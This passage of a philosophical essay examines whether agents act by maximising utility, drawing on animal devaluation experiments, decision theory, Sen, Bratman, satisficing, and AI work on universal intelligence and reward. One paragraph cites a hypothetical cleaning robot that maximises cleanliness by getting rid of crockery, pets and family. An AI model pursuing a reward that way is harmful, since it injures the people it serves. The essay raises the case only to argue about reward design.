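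Adams then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets had become repulsive. Rats that had earned 500 refused to eat the pellets but kept pressing about as often as rats that still liked them. Psychologists call this a habit. Before the illness, both groups had pressed the same lever for the same reward, and nobody could have told from a single press which rat was acting for the pellet.

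Long training doesn't always have this effect. Rats that learn to press two levers for two different foods often stay sensitive to the value of each food for much longer. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training failed to turn people's goal-directed actions into habits. So the number of rewarded presses can't be the only thing that turns an action into a habit, but the test still distinguishes the two.

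### Learning only what an action was worth

A program can earn as much reward as possible and still fail the test. Suppose that it keeps one number for each lever, and after each press updates it by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward received − old estimate)

and then presses the lever with the higher estimate. One lever gives pellets worth 1, and after 50 presses its estimate has risen from 0 to 0.995. The other gives a different food worth 0.5, and its estimate has settled at about that. The program always presses the first lever, which is the best it can do.

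Now suppose that illness changes the worth of the pellets to −1 while the program is away from the levers. Only pressing the first lever can change its estimate, so the estimate is still 0.995 and the program goes straight back to that lever. If the lever still gave pellets, it would take three of them to bring the estimate below 0.5 and make the program switch. If the lever gives nothing, as in the rats' test, the estimate falls just as slowly as if the pellets were still good.

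A different program could store the fact that the first lever gives pellets, and look up what pellets are worth before each press. It would compare −1 with 0.5 and switch at once. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this program model-based, because it has a model of what its actions lead to, and call the other model-free. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever is more certain at the time. Stored estimates become more reliable with practice, which would explain why well-trained rats tend to keep pressing.

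The model-free program chooses by evaluating actions on their past results, but it has no record of what those results were. If we call it a value maximiser, we can correctly predict what it does while the pellets keep their value, but we will be wrong as soon as they become worthless to it. Like the utility curve fitted to birds in a mild week, the description leaves out whatever would explain the change.

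According to Okasha, Dickinson also requires a goal-directed action to be sensitive both to whether the animal currently wants the outcome and to whether the action causes it. Wayne Hershberger showed in 1986 how behaviour can have one kind of sensitivity without the other. He built a runway in which a bowl of food moved away from a chick twice as fast as the chick approached, and came closer if the chick walked away. The chicks kept running after the food, and so never got it. They surely wanted it, but they didn't learn that walking away would bring it to them.

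A thermostat fails in the same way. If a room is at 18 degrees and we turn the dial down from 20 to 15, the heater switches off at once, so the thermostat's behaviour does depend on its current setting. But if we connect the thermostat to an air conditioner instead, it will keep turning the air conditioner on as the room gets colder. The marble has no setting to change. Okasha thinks Dickinson is too strict in requiring causal knowledge for acting on beliefs and desires, and prefers to ask whether the behaviour is so flexible that no simpler explanation will do. That seems a reasonable view of the chicks, although it makes the answer depend on how hard somebody has looked for a simpler explanation.

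### With and without a reason in mind

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, uses the same kind of experiment to argue that an action can have a purpose even if the agent never thinks about reasons. In Butterfill's version, the rat falls ill after drinking sugar solution and returns to the lever without tasting it again. It presses as hard as ever, but when it then gets some of the solution, it avoids it and stops pressing. Butterfill thinks that the rat at first still wants the solution because it doesn't yet know that it has come to dislike it, and that associations can't explain this.

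This seems to contradict Dickinson, who treats carrying on after the reward has lost its value as the mark of a habit. The two can be reconciled, because rats often have to taste a food again to learn that they no longer like it. Adams and Dickinson's rats could do this because they encountered the pellets again in later sessions before the final test. But the behaviour in Butterfill's version doesn't by itself show that the rat has a purpose, because the model-free program would also press at first and stop after some unpleasant results. To distinguish a purposeful rat from the program, one has to let the rat taste the solution away from the lever and then see whether it presses less when the lever delivers nothing. When Bernard Balleine and Dickinson did this, the rats did press less, so Butterfill's conclusion about rats is sounder than the simplified argument for it.

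Butterfill calls actions like the rat's "information-based but unreflective". People perform them too. Someone who runs for a bus wants to catch it, and running is in fact a sensible way to do that, but they may not have considered whether it will get them there in time or make the driver wait. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan explain such actions by what they are for, meaning the conditions under which they normally succeed.

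Other actions happen partly because the agent regards something as a reason for them. Butterfill's example is Tom, who wants to impress his passenger Ayesha and overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His action has a purpose, but it is irrational by his own standards. We can't show this from the conditions under which the action would normally succeed alone. We have to mention what Tom himself takes to count against it. Butterfill concludes that neither kind of explanation covers every purposive action.

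Tom's case supports this better than the rat's, because it depends on what he knows rather than on how he would respond to a change. A defender of the Millikan view might still reply that overtaking has impressed people often enough in the past, and that Tom's knowledge merely failed to stop him. That reply explains why he overtook, but not why he would feel foolish afterwards.

### Does the brain compute value?

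If people choose by comparing values, their brains should contain something that functions as a value. Many neuroscientists think they have found it in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and the neighbouring ventromedial frontal lobe. Activity there rises and falls with how much a person or monkey wants what is on offer, whether it is juice, food or money.

Such a correlation doesn't show that choices depend on the activity. In 2011 Nathalie Camille and colleagues therefore gave a GARP test to people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe. These patients contradicted themselves more often when choosing between bundles of snacks than did healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. The researchers concluded that the region is critical for choosing the highest-value option.

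The result shows that the region matters for consistent choice, but not what it contributes. Damaging the switch that sends the bird to one feeding place or the other might also make its choices inconsistent, even though the switch never held a value for either place. A careful shopper can also fail GARP just because their hand slips. In 2022 Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable tested patients with this kind of damage using a method that allows choices to vary from one occasion to the next. The patients' choices were less stable than other people's, but they still fitted preferences that didn't run in circles. So the damage seems to make preferences noisier rather than abolish them.

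Benjamin Hayden, who co-wrote the macaque gambling study, and Yael Niv made a more general case against value signals in 2021. They argued that economists' success in describing choices by values is no reason to expect values in the brain, because an animal can learn which action to take without working out what any option is worth. They also argued that the supposed value signals could reflect things that accompany value, such as attention, the sensory qualities of the reward or preparation for a movement.

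Such an animal could store a single number h, starting at 0, and choose the left feeder with probability 1/(1 + e^(−h)). When it gets food from the left feeder, h rises by the probability it had given to choosing right, and when it gets food from the right feeder, h falls by the probability it had given to choosing left. After one success on the left, h is 0.5 and the probability of choosing left is 62%. If the left feeder gives food more often, the animal will usually come to prefer it, without estimating how much food either feeder gives.

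A neuroscientist who recorded h would find that it tended to be higher when the left feeder was better, and might report it as a signal for relative value. To tell the two apart, the neuroscientist could wait until the animal had learned its preference and then improve both feeders by the same amount. An estimate of each feeder's value should rise, while a tendency to go left need not change. Habits may not require values either. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig showed in 2019 that a model that only becomes more likely to repeat what it has often done reproduces many findings about habits, including the rats' failure to stop pressing after long training.

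Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from experiments that interfere with the signals. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed small electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that were choosing between two juices. The stronger currents made the monkeys' choices more erratic, while the weaker ones shifted them towards one juice or the other. The direction of the shift depended on the range of amounts offered of each juice, as expected if the current added to the value that the neurons assigned to each. Interfering with a signal that merely accompanies choice wouldn't have this effect. Hayden and Niv can still say that the current would also shift choices if it strengthened a tendency to choose one juice, but they would need to explain why the direction depends on the range of amounts.

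In a 2017 devaluation test, Justin Reber and colleagues let people with and without ventromedial frontal damage eat one of two snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those without the damage then stopped choosing the action that led to that snack, but those with it tended to keep choosing it, even though they liked the snack less. So the region helps people to act on what an outcome is worth to them now. But to pass the test, a person only has to recognise that the action leads to a snack they no longer want. This doesn't require placing the two snacks on a common scale, let alone finding the best of everything available.

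## Does maximising utility capture what it is to act for reasons?

A person who stops choosing a snack because she has had enough of it is acting for a reason. She believes that choosing the snack would get her more of it, and she no longer wants any. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis argued that seeing something as an agent means finding beliefs and desires like these, which make its behaviour roughly rational. Both used decision theory to state precisely how beliefs and desires relate to rational behaviour. If they are right, a creature whose behaviour didn't even roughly maximise expected utility would have no beliefs or desires, and so couldn't act for reasons.

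### Working out what Karl wants

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must use general principles about people to work out what he believes, wants and means. The Rationalization Principle requires the interpreter to ascribe beliefs and desires that give whatever Karl does the highest expected utility. If his arm goes up, he must want something that raising it would help to bring about. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should ascribe the beliefs and desires that Karl ought to have, given his upbringing and the evidence he has met.

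Lewis thought decision theory organises platitudes about belief, desire and choice that everyone already accepts, rather than importing a technical theory into everyday life. These principles also help to define the words "belief" and "desire", since nothing counts as Karl's beliefs and desires unless it more or less fits the principles.

Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that Lewis's principles may fit any behaviour Karl could produce. That is true of the Rationalization Principle by itself, because Shah's utility function for the twitching robot satisfies it. The Principle of Charity rules that function out if nothing in the robot's history gives it a reason to want one exact sequence of twitches. But then we are distinguishing agents from twitching robots mostly by charity and very little by maximisation.

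Davidson tried to show how an interpreter could get started. In *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?* he used a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that a sentence is true. If we give learning nothing new a value of 0, then for any sentence A

P(A) × V(A) + P(not A) × V(not A) = 0

where P is the person's degree of belief and V is the value of the news. Suppose that a woman is planning a picnic, that news of sunshine has a value of 1 for her, and that news of no sunshine has a value of −4. The equation then gives P(sunshine) = 0.8. Sunshine is only mildly good news because she was already expecting it.

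It also follows that she can't rank both a sentence and its negation above one that is true whatever happens. Davidson argued that an interpreter could use this fact to identify her words for "not" and "and" before understanding anything else she says. He wanted to show what makes thoughts and words interpretable in principle, not to describe how people learn to understand each other.

Beliefs also make it possible to be wrong. In *Problems in the Explanation of Action*, Davidson describes monkeys that give a certain cry when there is danger, and sometimes give it when there isn't. He argues that this is a mistake only if the monkeys believe there is danger. Otherwise they have merely responded to something that usually accompanies danger.

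### Summaries or causes?

Davidson and Lewis took beliefs and desires to be real features of people, but many economists take utilities to be just a convenient summary of choices. On this behavioural interpretation, preferring tea to coffee just means that one chooses tea, or would choose it, when both are available. Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the main advantage of this interpretation is its scope, since the same theory can cover choices made from habit, impulse or a sense of duty, and even the choices of rats and pigeons.

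The disadvantage is that "she chose tea because it had more utility" then means only that she chose tea because she chooses tea. The economist Ian Little replied to this sort of complaint in 1949 by comparing preferences to a map. A map of England is based only on the terrain, yet he thought it explained the terrain. A map shows how one hill lies in relation to others, and a utility function can likewise show how one choice fits in with the rest. But the utility function doesn't explain why she chooses tea, just as the map doesn't explain why there is a hill in Derbyshire.

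Davidson made a similar complaint about the philosopher Carl Hempel, who wanted to explain actions by adding the premise that the agent is rational. According to *Problems in the Explanation of Action*, the "laws" of decision theory define what it is to be rational. We can establish that someone is rational only by checking that these laws fit her, so her rationality can't explain why they fit.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that a representation theorem can't show that utilities are more than summaries. They point out that we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but that doesn't make it one. In their other example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in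 danger but still acts to keep her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same beliefs and utilities as before, even though his actual beliefs and desires have changed.

Davidson and Lewis could reply that the story is impossible, because part of having certain beliefs and desires is acting on them. They may be right, but this is a claim about minds and is not part of any theorem about preferences.

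### The same choices from different minds

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows how an expected utility maximiser's choices can also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Take each probability p and replace it with

b = 9p + 1

so that impossibility gets 1 and certainty gets 10. The woman planning the picnic then believes in sunshine to degree 8.2 and in no sunshine to degree 2.8. These add up to 11, although she is certain to degree 10 that one or the other will happen. Now suppose that she weights each utility by b − 1 instead of by a probability. Every option's score is nine times its expected utility, so she makes exactly the same choices.

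Perhaps b is just probability in other units. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, by Edward Elliott, asks when two such descriptions describe different psychologies and when they describe the same one. In Zynda's example they could well describe the same one, since b and p rank events in the same order of likelihood.

Jeffrey's theory allows a more troubling case. If no news could have a value as high as 2 for the woman, we can replace P with P × (1 − V/2) and V with V/(1 − V/2) for every sentence. Her degree of belief in sunshine falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while the value of that news rises from 1 to 2. The value of no sunshine goes from −4 to about −1.3. The equation still holds, and she ranks all sentences in the same order. She expects sunshine only on the first description, but we couldn't work out from her preferences which description is true.

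If she has just read a forecast giving an 80% chance of sunshine, the Principle of Charity favours the first description. But the interpreter can't use this evidence until he knows that she understood the forecast, which is already a fact about her mind. Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson raise this problem in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, arguing that interpretation based on existing decision theories must fail in one of three ways: it doesn't settle which interpretation is right, it doesn't apply to ordinary people, or it relies on information the interpreter can't have.

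Ordinary people break the conditions of the theorems. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Meacham and Weisberg accept that one can always explain this by a special love of bargains. But if utility has to include every impulse, bias and habit, it becomes whatever is left of preference once we have taken out belief, and saying that people maximise it is trivial. If we instead define utility as the number that the theorem assigns, people who break the conditions have no utilities at all, although they obviously have desires.

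Lewis required only that Karl fit the principles more or less. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories at the same level of abstraction fit people better, such as prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. This leaves only the rough claim that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. We knew that without a theorem, and it doesn't favour expected utility theory over its rivals.

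### What a mental explanation has to add

The explanation "she chose the tea because it had more utility" is circular unless it refers to a state that we could in principle detect without looking at the choice. We might ask her beforehand, see whether she is disappointed when the tea runs out, or change what she believes about the tea and predict a different choice.

That state must also have caused the choice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, Davidson saw that people often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. A man may know that visiting his aunt would please her and improve his inheritance. Both reasons favour the visit, but adding their utilities together doesn't show which one caused him to go.

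A desire and a belief can even cause behaviour without being the reasons for which someone acts. In another of Davidson's examples, a climber holds a second man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief cause him to let go, and letting go may even have the highest expected utility for him, but he doesn't do it for that reason. Davidson required that the reasons cause the action "in the right way", and doubted that anyone could spell out what the right way was.

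Thoma thinks that decision-theoretic preferences are too detailed to serve as reasons. Her example is her own choice of coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. To fit both choices with one consistent ranking, we would have to define outcomes such as "drinks tea, has an important meeting, and isn't using up the last tea bag". Thoma doubts that people who choose without much thought have any attitude to such detailed outcomes. Even if they do, citing that attitude doesn't show that the meeting mattered and the tea bag didn't, whereas her wish to stay calm does, and would also lead us to expect her to avoid coffee before an exam.

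She concludes that we should treat the preferences in the model as summaries of choice and use them as clues to a person's more general desires. Okasha argues that the mental interpretation is better for describing behaviour, while the behavioural one is indispensable for saying how people ought to choose. The mental interpretation is more informative than the behavioural one where experiments find something that works as a value, as those on monkeys choosing between juices may have done.

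### The smaller apple

Even if utilities are real mental states, people might act for reasons other than getting what they most want. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer retell an example from the economist Amartya Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. Two children have a large apple and a small one. The first child lets the second choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. When the first says the small one, the second replies that he got what he wanted.

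The first child would have chosen the small apple, but he plainly isn't pleased to have it. Sen distinguished two explanations for such a choice. If it came from sympathy, the other child's enjoyment of the large apple would make him happier. If it came from commitment, he would have left her the large apple because he thought he should, even though this would make him worse off. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that sympathy is less of a problem for the standard theory. An economist can add other people's enjoyment to the child's utility. But if utility measures how well off he is, acting from commitment can lower it.

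Peacock also discusses the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan's doubt that Sen's example shows commitment at all, and develops an account in which the child is following a norm. We can include the norm in the description of the outcomes. The child might then rank them as follows, from best to worst: being given the large apple, politely taking the small one, having the small one because somebody else grabbed the large one, and grabbing the large one himself. This ranking is consistent, and it explains both his choice and his annoyance. It also predicts that he would accept the large apple if the other child insisted.

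So whether the child chose against his own preference depends on what we mean by "preference". The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines it as a comparison that takes everything relevant into account, including norms, and in that sense the child did what he preferred. Sen argued that this single ranking combines different motives. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts that Sen saw choice as a compromise among several considerations, with one's own welfare perhaps only one of them. If a coin toss had decided who got which apple, the child would have hoped for the large one. The ranking can accommodate that hope too, but it doesn't separate the effect of liking apples from the effect of good manners on his behaviour.

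Peacock connects commitment with the idea that some reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they concern what the agent does rather than what happens. Someone committed to not lying might refuse to tell one lie even if it would stop two other people from lying. A utility function that only counted lies would rank telling the lie above refusing. To fit her refusal, the function has to depend on who tells the lie, and perhaps when, because she may also refuse to lie today to avoid telling two lies tomorrow. We can write down such a function, but it looks much more like a rule about her conduct than a measure of how good the results are.

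### The last apple in the bowl

In his later work, Sen describes a guest who won't take the last apple from a bowl. She takes apple A when the bowl also holds apple B, but takes nothing when A is the only apple left. If utility depends only on what she ends up with, having A must give her at least as much utility as having no apple, and also less.

Unless she is indifferent between the options, her behaviour breaks a consistency condition that economists usually impose, which is that an option chosen from a larger menu should still be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. Yet nobody would call her confused. Sen compared her with someone who accepts an invitation to tea but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. That guest learns something about the host from the menu, but the woman learns nothing new about apples when only one is left. She leaves it because taking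 it would be rude.

The natural reply is to treat "an apple" and "the last apple" as different outcomes. This restores consistency, but unlimited relabelling would make any behaviour consistent. How many numbers we need depends on how we relabel. With ten dishes there are 1,023 possible menus, and giving each dish a separate utility on every menu that contains it takes 5,120 numbers instead of ten. A single penalty for taking the last of anything adds only one number, and it also applies to other foods, such as biscuits.

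Sen suggested in 1997 that we could leave her tastes unchanged and treat good manners as a constraint she imposes on herself. She first removes "take the last apple" from the menu and then picks the best of what remains. She is still maximising value, but her rule, not the maximising, explains why she left the apple. Her taste for apples explains only what she does when the rule doesn't apply.

### Plans

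The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Suppose a man can stop at one of two bookshops on his way home and finds them equally attractive. He decides on the first. He still finds the two equally attractive, but his behaviour changes. He works out where to park near the first shop, turns down a meeting that would make him late, and stops thinking about the other.

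On Bratman's account, an intention settles what the man is to do. It gives him new problems to solve, such as where to park, and rules out options that don't fit with it. It also tends to persist unless something important changes. A desire does none of this, since he can want to visit both shops while knowing that he can't.

Defenders of maximisation can explain why someone who sticks to his plans would do well. If reconsidering his route takes three minutes and has a one in ten chance of finding another that saves ten minutes, he loses two minutes on average each time he reconsiders. A person with limited time should therefore adopt a policy of sticking to his plans unless he learns something new. Bratman agreed that plans are useful for this reason.

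But a policy's usefulness doesn't show that each action under it maximises anything. If a parking space opens up outside the second shop, the man may drive past it because he intends to go to the first, even though stopping would now be slightly more convenient. Calculating expected utility could explain why people form plans at all, but still leave out the intention that explains why this man drives past the space.

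### When neither option is better

The bookshops are equally good, but some options may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other, like the egg and the album that Thornley's collector couldn't rank. The philosopher Joseph Raz discussed a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where there may be no fact about which is better or whether they are equally good. If the values are incommensurable in this way, the chooser has no single quantity to maximise.

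We can describe her with two utility functions instead of one. Suppose the first, which stresses music, gives 10 to the clarinet, 6 to law and 7 to law with a higher salary. The second, which stresses security, gives them 5, 9 and 10. One option is better than another only if both functions rate it higher. Law with the higher salary is then better than law without it, but neither law job is better or worse than the clarinet. She can still follow the rule of never choosing an option when a better one is available. Sen applied this rule to the old story of the donkey that starves between two haystacks. Even if the donkey can't rank the haystacks, eating from either is better than starving, so it has good reason to do so.

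This weaker kind of maximising explains why she doesn't take the badly paid law job, but not why she became a lawyer rather than a clarinettist. Her reasons do explain her choice in one sense, since she wanted security and law offered it, but she would have had an equally intelligible reason for choosing the clarinet.

An economist may answer that her decision reveals how much she values security compared with music. That would be convincing if she made the same trade-off in her other decisions. But if she tossed a coin, or would have chosen differently the following week, her decision doesn't reveal this. The same may be true of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects, who deliberately varied their answers when neither lottery was clearly better.

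### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon thought that people and animals rarely look for the best option and instead search until they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer quote his 1956 conclusion that organisms "do not, in general, 'optimize'".

A common reply is that satisficing is maximising once we count the cost of searching. Suppose that someone is selling a piano, gets one offer a week, and pays for storage while she waits. Offers are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000. If she has an offer of $800, next week's offer has a 20% chance of being higher, and will then be $100 higher on average, so waiting gains her $20 on average. If storage also costs $20 a week, $800 is exactly the point at which she should stop. In general, the best threshold t for a weekly cost c satisfies

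(1,000 − t)² / 2,000 = c

| Weekly storage cost | Lowest offer she should accept |
|---|---|
| $5 | $900 |
| $20 | $800 |
| $80 | $600 |

A seller who maximises her expected gain therefore behaves just like a satisficer who thinks that $800 is good enough. To tell them apart, we could raise the storage cost to $80. The maximiser will lower her threshold to $600 at once, while a satisficer with a fixed standard will keep waiting for $800. Simon's satisficers can also lower their standards when good options prove hard to find, so the satisficer may end up at $600 too. But she would lower her standard because weeks had passed without a good enough offer, not because she had worked out what the higher storage cost implies.

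The maximising seller also has to know how offers are distributed and solve the equation. Both take effort, so perhaps she should first calculate how much effort to spend on them. That calculation takes effort too, and the regress ends only if she settles on a method without having shown that it is best. An economist can still say that she behaves as if she had solved the whole problem, but that doesn't give her reason for accepting $800, which may simply have been that she thought it was a fair price for an old piano.

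Search costs can't explain every case in which someone passes up a better option. The philosopher Michael Slote imagined someone at work in the afternoon, with a fridge full of free snacks beside her desk. She would enjoy one, and it wouldn't harm her, but she is content as she is and doesn't take it. She has already found the better option and could take it with almost no effort. One could say that she must value moderation more than the snack, but this would need evidence other than the refusal itself, such as her admiring moderation in other people or regretting the afternoons when she gave in.

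## Is being intelligent the same as being good at maximising?

Nobody would call the office worker stupid for leaving the snack in the fridge, since she could have taken it whenever she liked. But we might call someone stupid if they wanted the snack and couldn't work out how to open the fridge. Many AI researchers accordingly define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. If they are right, a perfectly intelligent system would be a perfect maximiser.

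### Scoring an agent in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offer the most ambitious version of this idea. Intelligence, they write, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. A reward is a number that shows how well the agent is doing, and the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. The universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is

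Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and this total can never exceed 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of everything the environment might do. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra digit halves the environment's weight.

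Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58.

A toy version of the sum uses three slot machines instead of infinitely many environments. Each machine has a left and a right button, runs for ten rounds, and pays 0.1 whenever the player presses the correct button. On the first machine, left is always correct. On the second, the correct button alternates, starting with left. The third follows an irregular list: left, left, right, right, left, right, right, left, right, left. Suppose the shortest programs for the three machines have 3, 5 and 13 digits, which gives them weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/8,192.

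| Player | Always left | Alternating | Irregular list | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Follows the irregular list on every machine | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.075 |
| Assumes the simplest machine that fits the results so far | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.153 |

The specialist does slightly worse than the random player because its one skill adds almost nothing to its score. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score for the same reason. They rank it below a simple program that just records which actions have led to reward.

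No player could score higher than the third one on this sum. Its full-scale counterpart is an imaginary agent called AIXI, which considers every environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, so at the top of this scale, being intelligent and maximising expected reward are the same thing. No computer could run AIXI or calculate anyone's exact score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates scores by testing agents on a sample of randomly generated environments.

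Even on this view, a less intelligent agent can do better on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying "yes" earns the player $10 each time until the thirteenth, when it gets the player shot. An intelligent player says "yes" and dies, while someone too dim to notice the pattern may say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the more intelligent answer, because the evidence favoured it.

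The formula can't rank anybody without some such weights, but these are a weak point because the length of a program depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the irregular list takes 3 digits and "always left" takes 13. The specialist's score would then rise to 0.138, far ahead of the random player's. Legg and Hutter accepted that the choice of language can change the ranking, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable language can bring any computable policy as close as one likes to the maximum score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

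### Is reward enough?

Legg and Hutter's formula measures intelligence but doesn't explain where it comes from. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that it comes from maximising reward. To keep its hunger low, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead thieves. Other rewards would require much the same abilities. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, build vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. Silver and colleagues conclude that in a sufficiently complex world, maximising even a simple reward requires most or all of the abilities we call intelligence. They also conjecture that a powerful enough agent could learn these abilities by trial and error.

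Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. It received a reward only at the end of each game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately, but AlphaZero learned them together and found new opening moves.

Silver and colleagues concede that one can produce any behaviour by choosing a reward to fit it, as Shah did for the twitching robot. They make the stronger claim that abilities arise from rewards that don't specify them. The pebble reward includes nothing about tides, so an agent that came to understand tides in order to collect more pebbles would support this claim.

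Glukhov disagrees in *Reward is not enough* (2022), starting with another of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. They expect it to learn to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov points out that it could also get rid of the crockery, the pets and the family. A designer has to add constraints to prevent this, and these come from the designer's intelligence rather than from the robot's pursuit of reward. This is a good argument against the idea that a simple reward will produce the particular abilities we want. It is less effective against the general claim, because getting rid of the family would also require considerable intelligence.

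Even if maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, it might not explain the intelligence we find. Winning the lottery is enough to make someone rich, but most rich people got their money in other ways. Language models acquired much of their ability by learning to predict the next word in text written by people, although developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning. Calling each correct prediction a reward would make the hypothesis cover any training method that uses a score. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticises Silver and colleagues for citing evidence that fits their hypothesis without considering other explanations.

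The same reward can also lead to very different abilities. A squirrel gets through the winter by remembering where it put its nuts, and a dormouse by storing fat and hibernating. Both avoid starvation, so to explain the squirrel's memory we also need to know about its body, its surroundings and how it learns. Silver and colleagues agree that different environments produce different abilities. But how an agent learns matters even when the environment and the reward are the same. The two lever-pressing programs earned the same pellets in training, but only the one with a model of its actions could adapt when the pellets went bad.

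Glukhov's discussion of how to send messages reliably brings out another gap. Suppose that each copy of a message gets lost with probability 0.1, that sending a copy costs $1, and that failing to deliver the message at all costs $1,000. The expected cost of sending N copies is

1,000 × 0.1^N + N

or $12 for two copies, $4 for three and $4.10 for four. An optimiser would therefore send three. However carefully it adjusts N, it will never arrive at a block code, which adds a short summary to a long stretch of data so that the receiver can repair errors. Glukhov infers that no agent trained on a single reward could reinvent such codes. That doesn't follow, because an agent that searched through possible programs instead of values of N might find one. But maximising only selects from the options a system can consider, and a large part of intelligence seems to lie in thinking of better options.

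### Goals that rewards leave out

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed the "reward hypothesis", which says that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 2021 proof by Abel and other colleagues that the simplest kind of reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience, can't express every goal. For any finite environment of the standard type, we can divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones in a way that no such reward reproduces.

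For example, an actor has to play two scenes with either an English or a French accent, and she can choose either as long as she uses it in both. Let the rewards be E1 and F1 for the two accents in the first scene, and E2 and F2 in the second. The consistent performances earn E1 + E2 and F1 + F2, and the mixed ones earn E1 + F2 and F1 + E2. The two consistent performances together earn the same total as the two mixed ones, so they can't both beat the mixed ones. We can solve the problem by making the reward in the second scene depend on the first, so that she gets 1 if she uses the same accent again.

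Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a reward without memory is enough. The agent's preferences over histories must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Together, these conditions allow us to build up the value of a history one event at a time:

value(event, then the rest) = reward(event) + γ(event) × value(the rest)

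where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the event. Putting the same event in front of two histories can therefore shrink the difference in value between them, but can't reverse it. The actor breaks this condition, because an English first scene makes her prefer English in the second, while a French one makes her prefer French.

An agent that meets only the first four conditions still has a reward, which is the change in utility that each new event brings. But the agent may have to remember its entire history to calculate this reward.

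Allowing memory doesn't help with every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the conditions also exclude goals whose values we can't compare or measure on one scale, such as those of Raz's student choosing between law and the clarinet. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue for keeping several rewards separate instead of adding them into one number. In Legg and Hutter's environments, rewards can depend on the past, so an actor can score higher for being consistent. But their formula always uses a single number, so it can't represent the student's goals as she sees them. This is a gap in the measure, because being unable to rank two careers doesn't make her less intelligent.

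Bowling and colleagues also warn against defining a goal as a policy to follow, because the agent would then need intelligence for almost nothing except carrying out the policy. They prefer to define goals without reference to any particular environment, so that the agent still has to work out how to achieve them. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon without getting injured. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

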